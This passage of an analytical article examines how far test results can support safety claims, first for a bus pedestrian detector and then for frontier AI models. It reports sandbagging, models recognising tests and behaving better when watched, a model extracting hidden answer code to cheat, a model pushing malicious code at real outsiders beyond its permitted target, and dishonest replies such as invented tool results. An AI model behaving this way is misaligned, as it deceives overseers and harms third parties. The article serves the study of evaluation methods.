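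The simulator premise matters most for the pedestrian detector. Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave the car the true positions of everything around it, both in the simulated laps and in their track tests with virtual traffic, so their crash rate excludes perception errors. A similar test of the bus would leave out the detector altogether, so the operator would need simulated images realistic enough for the detector to make the same mistakes as on the street.

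Sampling alone cannot prove that a sampler has reached every failure region. For conventional software, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines sampling with automated reasoning, which can settle some regions exactly so that only the rest need sampling. Such reasoning is mostly infeasible for large neural networks, so ordinary, unaccelerated runs remain the best general check. Engineers should also repeat the search after each update, because a sampler trained on the old version's weaknesses may miss new ones.

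A random held-out sample of real encounters needs no simulator, and each kind of encounter appears in it with its natural probability. Its main weakness is its small size, which the width of its confidence interval reflects. The interval from an accelerated evaluation accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that any of the three premises above is false. The operator can therefore use the real test to check the simulated one. If an accelerated evaluation gave a miss rate of one in ten million for a detector that had missed 20 of 20,000 real pedestrians, the operator should conclude that the traffic model, the simulator or the sampler was wrong.

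## Evaluation results as evidence that a frontier AI model is safe

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, also use test results to argue that their systems are safe. Unlike a pedestrian detector, which has one task, a frontier model can write software, answer questions about virology and operate other programs. Its developers therefore have to consider many possible harms, including some that have never happened.

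They draw two kinds of conclusion from evaluations. An inability claim is that the model cannot do a dangerous thing, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon, however hard somebody tries to make it. A propensity claim is that the model will not do it, even if it could. Both need the premises that apply to a detector, and some further ones:

| | The model cannot do it | The model will not do it |
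|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Evaluators got as much out of the model as anyone else could | Evaluators tried the requests and pressures that would bring out the behaviour |
| Tasks | A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real thing | The tests include the kinds of situation in which the model would misbehave |
| Domain of use | The claim still holds when users add tools, memory or other models | Good behaviour carries over to situations nobody tested |

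The last row is especially difficult because a general-purpose model has no fixed operational profile. Its users keep finding new uses for it, and there are no records to sample for a catastrophic misuse that has never happened.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. In a test for dangerous abilities, poor elicitation, such as a clumsy prompt or a missing tool, makes the model look safer than it is. A badly set up test of a pedestrian detector has the opposite effect, because the detector misses more people and looks worse than it is.

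*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw on a cybersecurity benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Allowing more attempts can make a large difference by itself. AI Lab Watch points out that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow multiple attempts.

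Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations establish a lower bound but not an upper bound on a model's abilities, because a better method might succeed where the evaluators failed. This is logically right, though repeated failure by skilled teams is still some evidence of inability. They accept that evaluations could in principle rule out misuse, since evaluators need only be better than the people who would misuse the model. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, especially if they have a version without safety training or can train the model for the dangerous task. Evaluators may not outdo a state, and they lose their advantage if somebody steals the model.

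There is no such yardstick for a model that pursues harmful aims on its own, because it might use abilities that no human evaluator discovered. Tests of propensity have a similar weakness. Evaluators can give a model a chance to do harm when it appears to be unobserved. Taking that chance is important evidence about the model, but a model that doesn't take it may be harmless or may have recognised the test.

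### Construct validity

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the property it is supposed to measure. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined the property, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

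One way to check a benchmark is to see whether it ranks models in the same order as other tests of the same property. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of them for this comparison. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. In one analysis, a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept.

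Their clearest example is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark reported in recent commercial releases, so a developer could report progress on bias when the model had only become better at reading carefully.

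Weak agreement does not prove the tests are bad, since a word like "bias" may cover several different properties. Benchmarks for over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests, did agree with one another and were clearly distinct from tests of general ability.

A simple baseline can show that a benchmark is a poor measure. In *R-Judge*, models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are safe. According to *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a rule that always answers "unsafe" scores higher on *R-Judge* than five of the systems tested.

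*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found the same neglect of severity that affects pedestrian detection. Of 210 safety benchmarks, 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. The paper also classed 81% of the benchmarks as testing only already known risks.

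### Fixed items and the wider population

Even a valid test contains only some of the questions that its makers could have asked. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication, therefore separate two quantities. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model answers item $i$ correctly, they are

$$\text{benchmark accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad \text{generalized accuracy} = \mathbb{E}[p_I].$$

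Benchmark accuracy is the average over the $n$ fixed items, while generalized accuracy is the average over a wider population of similar questions, from which $I$ is a random draw.

Suppose a model always answers the same 80 of 100 benchmark questions correctly and the other 20 incorrectly. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with no uncertainty. If the 100 questions are a random sample of a wider population, the 95% interval for its generalized accuracy runs from about 72% to 88%. Asking the model the same questions again would not narrow that interval.

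NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, describes results for 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. On a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty can narrow the intervals, but they require further assumptions.

A safety argument needs at least the generalized accuracy, because someone planning an attack will not stick to the benchmark's questions. But that figure still covers only questions like those in the test. If the test consists of multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods, even knowing the generalized accuracy exactly would not show whether the model could help someone through months of laboratory work.

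### The evidential ceiling

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the "evidential ceiling" to describe how much a clean result can show if the test is valid and its prompts are representative. The ceiling is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget.

Kaur compares two hypotheses about how often a model gives harmful answers: an elevated rate $p_u$ and an acceptable rate $p_s$. If the $n$ prompts are independent, a model with harm rate $p$ has a probability of $(1-p)^n$ of giving no harmful answer, as in the failure-free bound. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is therefore

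$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

The posterior odds of the elevated rate equal the prior odds multiplied by $\Lambda_0$. The table shows the effect of a clean result on 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| Elevated and acceptable rates | $\Lambda_0$ | Probability of the elevated rate, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
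| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% |

The clean result is strong evidence in the first row, where it changes the odds about 14-fold, and almost no evidence in the last. The small gap between the two rates in the last row is not the main reason, because $\Lambda_0$ would only fall to 0.59 even if the alternative to a rate of 0.1% were a model that never gave a harmful answer.

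A clean result can be strong evidence for a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% without being strong evidence that the model is safe. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% would have only a 7% chance of a clean result, so such a result suggests that the true rate is lower than either. The upper 95% confidence limit, which Kaur recommends reporting, is 0.57%. At that rate, a million requests like those in the test would produce about 5,700 harmful answers.

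The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, but benchmark makers often write many prompts from one template. If the 520 prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide as much information as roughly 153 independent prompts. The 14-fold change in the first row then shrinks to about twofold.

The unit of counting causes a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Kaur points out that users' risk depends on the proportion of responses that are harmful, which cannot be calculated from the published figures.

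When the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate, a developer who wants to cut the odds of the elevated rate to a tenth of their previous value needs clean results on 458 prompts if the elevated rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 460,514 if it is 0.001%. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as a feasible maximum. Even that many clean results could not halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that benchmarks can be informative about common harms, and that developers should rely on other evidence for very rare ones.

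Skilled elicitation can provide some of that evidence. Suppose a team of experts would succeed in 90% of campaigns against a model with a dangerous ability and in 10% against an acceptable one. One failed campaign would shift the odds by a factor of nine toward the model being acceptable, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. These are Kaur's illustrative figures. To measure real rates, developers have to run the same procedure on a reference model known to have the ability, and they almost never publish the result. A hundred prompts within one campaign count as a single trial, because the experts adapt each prompt to the previous answers.

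None of this applies to actual use unless the test prompts resemble those of real users. Kaur compared two benchmarks against 9,089 real user questions and found that the benchmarks covered a narrow and distinct range. This is unsurprising for tests made of attacks, and there is apparently no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

### Google DeepMind's inability claim

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relies on an inability claim. According to this argument, a model that covertly pursued its own aims could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning some grasp of its own circumstances and how to use that knowledge. The model did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, so Google DeepMind inferred that it lacked at least one of these abilities.

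The outside reviewers had judged the evidence weak as support for inability in deployment. A counter-case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains why:

- Nine of the eleven awareness tests have the same solution, which is to notice that the task requires changing a configuration file. The reviewers count about three distinct tests.
- The awareness tests record what the model does. It could fail because it is bad at using tools, or because it understands its situation and does not act on it.
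- Only two of the stealth tests, on covering up traces and evading a monitor, gave much support to the claim. Two others pointed weakly the other way.
- The evaluators mostly tested the model alone and in single sessions, while a deployed model may have tools, memory and information from earlier work.
- Google DeepMind did not rule out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.
- It gave no argument that behavioural tests are sufficient by themselves for a claim about severe harm.

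The reviewers consider any one of these objections sufficient if it is strong, but the objections are not equally persuasive. The overlap between the awareness tests is easy to check, and Google DeepMind could correct it by writing more varied tests. The reviewers also argue that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method of testing from the outside can demonstrate. No argument from tests alone could meet that standard, however good the tests, so this objection is mainly a reason to add other kinds of evidence. Google DeepMind had itself listed sandbagging, possible poor elicitation and unreliable human baselines as weaknesses.

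The reviewers also dispute that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. Google DeepMind's headline claim was that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned". That is much broader than a claim about scheming, although Google DeepMind could reply that its argument concerns scheming and not accidents.

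### What company reports leave out

Most companies' evaluation reports have contained far less argument than this. AI Lab Watch's 2025 critique compares reports from three developers. OpenAI said its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Its o3 model did well on one of four published biology tests and matched or clearly beat the expert baseline on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why it concluded from these results that the model was still below the threshold, or what results would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind published scores on six multiple-choice tests without a human comparison. Anthropic stated thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant.

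The critique does not show that these models were dangerous. One reader defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that tests rarely require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a high score may overstate how much a model would help in practice. That could well be true, but the companies would have to make the argument themselves. None of the three appears to have published a reply.

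Later reports partly answer this criticism. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argues from numbered claims, one of them about the model's limited abilities, and considers whether sandbagging could distort its assessment of those abilities. Its section on AI that automates research concludes that the catastrophic risk from such AI is very low. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that section in May with access to some unpublished material. It found significant problems with the analysis and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Because the report set out its argument, an outsider could at least identify where it failed, which is difficult when a report gives only scores.

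### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes evaluators cannot even agree on a score. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

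| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Its test set has few tasks long enough for such a capable model. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

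Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring honest programming. It is less suitable for showing that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, because finding and extracting hidden code may itself be a dangerous skill.

METR still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. The conclusion is reasonable, but it does not come from the test METR had set out to run. OpenAI also had to approve the published text. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, and warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

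METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's cheating and concealment were fairly easy to see, because OpenAI would probably have noticed worse tendencies too. METR might become more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, since the model could have learned to hide them. A clean result would then fit both a well-behaved model and a deceptive one, and METR considers it impossible to tell them apart with ordinary pre-release tests without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

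### The developers' case

Developers can reply that they do not use evaluations to prove safety. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, capability thresholds determine which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the model's risks, and a "Critical" model also needs safeguards during development. Wrongly placing a model below a threshold is the dangerous error, because the model could then lack safeguards it needs, while wrongly placing it above only leads the company to add unnecessary ones.

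A company can reduce that danger by assuming that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 explains that the company had decided to meet the stricter standard for all models more capable than Opus 4.5, so it would not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of whether a model had crossed the threshold. The report rates the risk of sabotage by the model as very low but not negligible. An earlier pilot report from Anthropic (2025) likewise based its conclusion on the model's abilities, its behaviour and the company's safeguards together.

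Benchmarks are usually better at ranking models than at measuring them in absolute terms, so it is also sensible to use the results to compare a new model with an earlier one. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risks remained low "given our current mitigations". This reasoning still requires a sound argument that Mythos Preview is safe with the same access and safeguards.

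Developers can also release a model in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a preview for a small group of trusted partners, held at the US government's request before general release. A staged release limits the damage from an ability that the evaluators missed and lets the company observe real use.

These are good reasons to use evaluations in present decisions, and even the critics want to keep using evaluations. Kaur calls adversarial testing the only systematic check on the deployment of manifestly dangerous systems. A rule that required proof of an upper bound on a model's abilities before release would probably block every release.

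But the argument then depends heavily on the safeguards, so it also needs evidence that they work. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers, so that its models don't help with biological weapons. In August 2026 it disclosed that the classifiers had been off for 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Tests of the model could not have revealed that the classifiers were off.

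The same disclosure raised Anthropic's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from very low to low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company kept its rating for automated research at low, but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy. Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, the results can no longer support a claim that the model lacks a capability. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore recommends that assessors examine incidents inside the company and whether its AI agents could do serious harm there undetected.

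## Models that recognise tests, and forecasts from simulated deployment

A pedestrian detector processes a test image exactly as it would process the same image from the street. A frontier model, however, may recognise from a task's wording or the surrounding tools that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently. A safety argument about such a model therefore needs the extra premise that testing does not change the behaviour in question.

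### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the size of the effect. Take some behaviour, such as covertly breaking a rule. $P_T$ is how often it occurs when tasks come with the usual signs of a test, and $P_D$ is how often it occurs when the same tasks come in a setting like ordinary use. The evaluation differential is

$$ED = P_T - P_D.$$

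In their example, a test finds scheming in 5% of runs, and the developer's limit is 10%. If scheming is 20 percentage points rarer in tests than in use, the rate in use is 25%, which exceeds the limit even though the model passed the test.

More tests of the same kind do not help. If $\hat P_T$ is the rate that evaluators observe, its error as an estimate of the rate in use has two parts:

$$\hat P_T - P_D = (\hat P_T - P_T) + ED$$

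Running more tests reduces the part in brackets, which is sampling error, but does not change the differential.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also prove that the differential cannot be determined from an average score. Suppose one model misbehaves in every test-like setting and in no ordinary one, while another misbehaves half the time in both. Both score 50% over an equal mix of settings, but the differential is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. Most real evaluations are worse, because they contain only test-like settings and so do not measure $P_D$ directly.

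If the signs of a test count as part of the input, the difference between tests and actual use can be treated as covariate shift. Reweighting the test cases cannot correct this shift if none of them resembles actual use.

The differential can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. A test that exaggerates a fault still puts an upper limit on how common the fault is, so evaluators need to know the direction of the differential even if they cannot measure its size.

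### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Evaluators need separate evidence for whether a model recognises a test, whether it mentions the test, and whether it behaves differently as a result. This is because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and even when it does mention the test, its behaviour can stay the same.

| Claim about the model | Evidence needed | Main weakness |
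|---|---|---|
| It recognises the test | Measurements of the network's internal activity | Few outsiders have access, and the methods may be wrong |
| It says so | Its answers and written reasoning | Silence does not show that it failed to recognise the test |
| It acts differently because of it | An experiment that changes the signs of a test but not the task | Even the altered test may differ from ordinary use |

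Models seem to recognise tests more often than their written output shows. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's tools found signs of unwritten suspicion in about 29% of Claude Mythos Preview's test transcripts. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite similar measurements by Anthropic, with signs of recognition on 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark and in 16% of a test for destructive actions, but in under 1% of real conversations. These figures do not show that recognition changed the models' behaviour, because nobody measured that behaviour in matching ordinary settings.

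OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming, ran the experiments that come closest, using a model they had trained to scheme less. Covert misbehaviour increased when they suppressed the model's reasoning about being in a test and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that at least part of the apparent improvement depended on the model's awareness of being tested. The rate of covert misbehaviour in ordinary use is still unknown, because suppressing this awareness in a test does not reproduce the conditions of ordinary use.

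A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that the effect may be growing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) took a task on which Anthropic's models often cheat and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% to 53%). The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.

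Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. This is compatible with peralice's result, because peralice's line mentioned the test's purpose as well as its existence.

### The UK AI Security Institute's comparison

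In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. Nine of the 43 runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise.

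*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises to find out how common such behaviour is. Each exercise specified a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and three newer Anthropic models did so in 1%, 0.3% and 0%.

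The newer Anthropic models also flagged the exercise as a possible test of their conduct much more often. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified such a test, though the question itself may have prompted the idea.

Two things changed at once, and either could have reduced the attacks. Anthropic may have trained the newer models to respect limits everywhere, or the newer models may behave no better than Mythos 5 in real work but be more careful when they suspect they are being checked. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they cannot confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment.

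The models' stated reasons don't show whether they held back because they suspected a test. When the newer Anthropic models held back, they mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, but a model that suspected a test might well write the same. Excluding runs in which the model mentioned a test would not settle the question either, because the model may have recognised the test without saying so. Better evidence would come from varying the signs of a test while keeping the model and the task fixed, or from records of real use.

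The improvement is also limited to Anthropic's models. OpenAI's rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's stated reasons for stopping were mostly practical obstacles, so its 0% may partly reflect a lack of ability. GPT-5.5 often continued the attack in a separate replication of the July incident.

The figure for GPT-6 Astra may instead be too pessimistic. In 89% of its runs, the model wrote that its tools were returning fabricated results, and a model that treats everyone in an exercise as fictional may attack more readily than it would in reality.

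Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence, because in the original incident Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated. In the replication, the researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample. When the notes also told it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 samples.

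### How deployment simulation works

Evaluators can avoid many of the signs of a test by starting from real conversations. OpenAI published a method for this in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Sample conversations at random from recent use of the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
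2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and apply it to the replies. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real replies from the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

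The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 categories. Eleven concerned harmful content or conversations, such as hate and encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine concerned dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done. They registered their hypotheses and scoring rules in advance.

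The simulated conversations look much more like real use than ordinary tests do. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour, it labelled as evaluations at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of ordinary tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. In tests for scheming, the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real use and 0.007% in simulation. These results are for one model, and a more capable one might notice small differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

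### Forecasts and outcomes

Williams and colleagues first checked whether the method predicted the direction of change from one model to the next. They compared it with an existing test that uses hard prompts, real prompts selected because they made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases and nine categories of harmful content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%) and the hard prompts predicted seven (54%).

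The two methods differed on only five of the 13 changes, and the simulation was right each time. Three of the five concerned extremism, where every model's measured failure rate on the hard prompts was zero. The researchers counted these ties as errors. Without them, the hard prompts were right on seven of the remaining ten changes, compared with nine for the simulation.

A perfect score on hard prompts can greatly understate the failure rate in use. GPT-5.4's failure rate on the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing was 0.0%, which implied about 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies in use. The simulation forecast 12.0 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 11.4.

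Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
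| Stating facts that its own reasoning marks as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had carried out a search. The forecast rate was 21 times too low, and the actual rate tripled instead of falling as forecast.

A developer could have made a simpler forecast by assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The registered measure scores how improbable the actual counts were under each forecast. By this measure, the simulation did better than the simpler forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but had no advantage overall ($p = 0.66$). The simulation was within a factor of two of the actual rate in 15 categories, compared with 13 for the simpler forecast. Each forecast was off by more than a factor of five in one category.

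Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Predicting such changes is the purpose of a forecast. But the comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only categories where assuming no change was bound to do badly, and a developer cannot know before release which categories those will be.

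The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The figures above come from the April forecasts, which were blind to the outcomes but made after the release. The March forecasts were not significantly better than either the old rates ($p = 0.64$) or the hard prompts ($p = 0.13$). The final advantage over the hard prompts in predicting rates ($p = 0.047$) depends on a correction the team made after seeing the outcomes, so it is not a confirmatory result.

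### Simulated environment and changed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, for instance in how the browser responds. It can also be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated the two after release by letting GPT-5.4 also continue conversations from its own period of use. Let $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ be its simulated rate of misbehaviour on conversations from GPT-5.2's period, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ its simulated rate on conversations from its own, and $r(5.4)$ its actual rate. Then

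$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual rate}} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first fraction compares old and new conversations in the same simulation, so it measures the effect of changed conversations. The second compares simulation and reality for the same model and period, so it measures the effect of the environment. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other below.

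The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so the simulated environment must account for at least an eightfold error in the forecast for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference, since corrected, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. This is encouraging because engineers can repair a simulator before release, when the conversations users will have afterwards are not yet available.

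Changes in the conversations still affect misbehaviour rates. These rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though updates to the models' instructions may explain part of the weekly variation. The team now thinks that sampling only the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

Outsiders can make forecasts from older public conversations, though less accurately. Forecasts from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often.

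### Premises that remain

For ordinary chat, deployment simulation gives much better support to the premises that the tests represent the conditions of use and that the model does not treat them as tests. It also gives developers a record of how accurate their forecasts have been, which a benchmark score does not. The sample comes from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, so it still needs to be checked that the new model was not trained on those conversations. Otherwise, the test data would not be independent of the training data.

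Simulated deployment is unlikely to reveal very rare harms. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Even the audit after release could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of about one in 35,000, assuming it would catch anything that occurred at least ten times in the sample. A fault just below that rate would occur nearly 3,000 times in 100 million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling, as in accelerated evaluation, but this works only for failures that the old conversations can provoke.

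Long tasks with tools are harder to simulate than chat. The main forecasts cover a single reply and leave out business customers, file attachments and OpenAI's coding agent. An unreleased model cannot safely repeat an old task on live systems, so the researchers had a second language model generate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff. They then had another model judge which record was real in pairs of real and simulated ones. The judge wrongly picked the simulated record in 11.6% of pairs at first, and in 49.5% once the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, and records of earlier tool use. Guessing would give 50%, so the judge could not reliably tell the improved simulation from the real records. However, the judge was based on GPT-5.4, and GPT-6 Astra usually dismissed the tool results that a different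 simulator produced in AISI's exercises.

Forecasts based on old conversations are less reliable for new kinds of use. If a release adds the ability to make payments, for example, no earlier conversation contains a request to pay somebody. The results for GPT-5.4 come from a series of fairly similar models, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

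Comparing forecasts with outcomes cannot reveal an error that the grader makes in both. If a grader misses half of all deceptive replies in the simulation and half in real use, the forecast can match the measured outcome even though both rates are half what they should be. People therefore have to check a sample of the grader's decisions, including replies it did not flag. Some of the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning and would become less accurate if future models wrote down less of it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and internal use, and audits that try to provoke misbehaviour.

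## Building a safety argument that uses test results soundly

The bus operator can repair the original argument by first claiming less. Whether the buses are safe depends on their brakes, radar and speed as well as on the detector, and the test measured only the detector. It could support a claim like this one:

> Until 30 June, on routes 1 to 12 and with the current cameras, version 4.2 of the detector misses at most 0.25% of pedestrians (95% confidence).

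This limit is higher than the measured rate of 0.1%. It is also higher than 0.145%, the limit for 20,000 independent encounters, because it allows for dependent tests, wrong labels and buses that leave the stated conditions.

### Adding up the sources of error

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, combine such allowances in one inequality. Slightly simplified, it is

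$$P(\text{failure without a warning}) \;\le\; (t+\ell)(1-d) + o\,(1-c).$$

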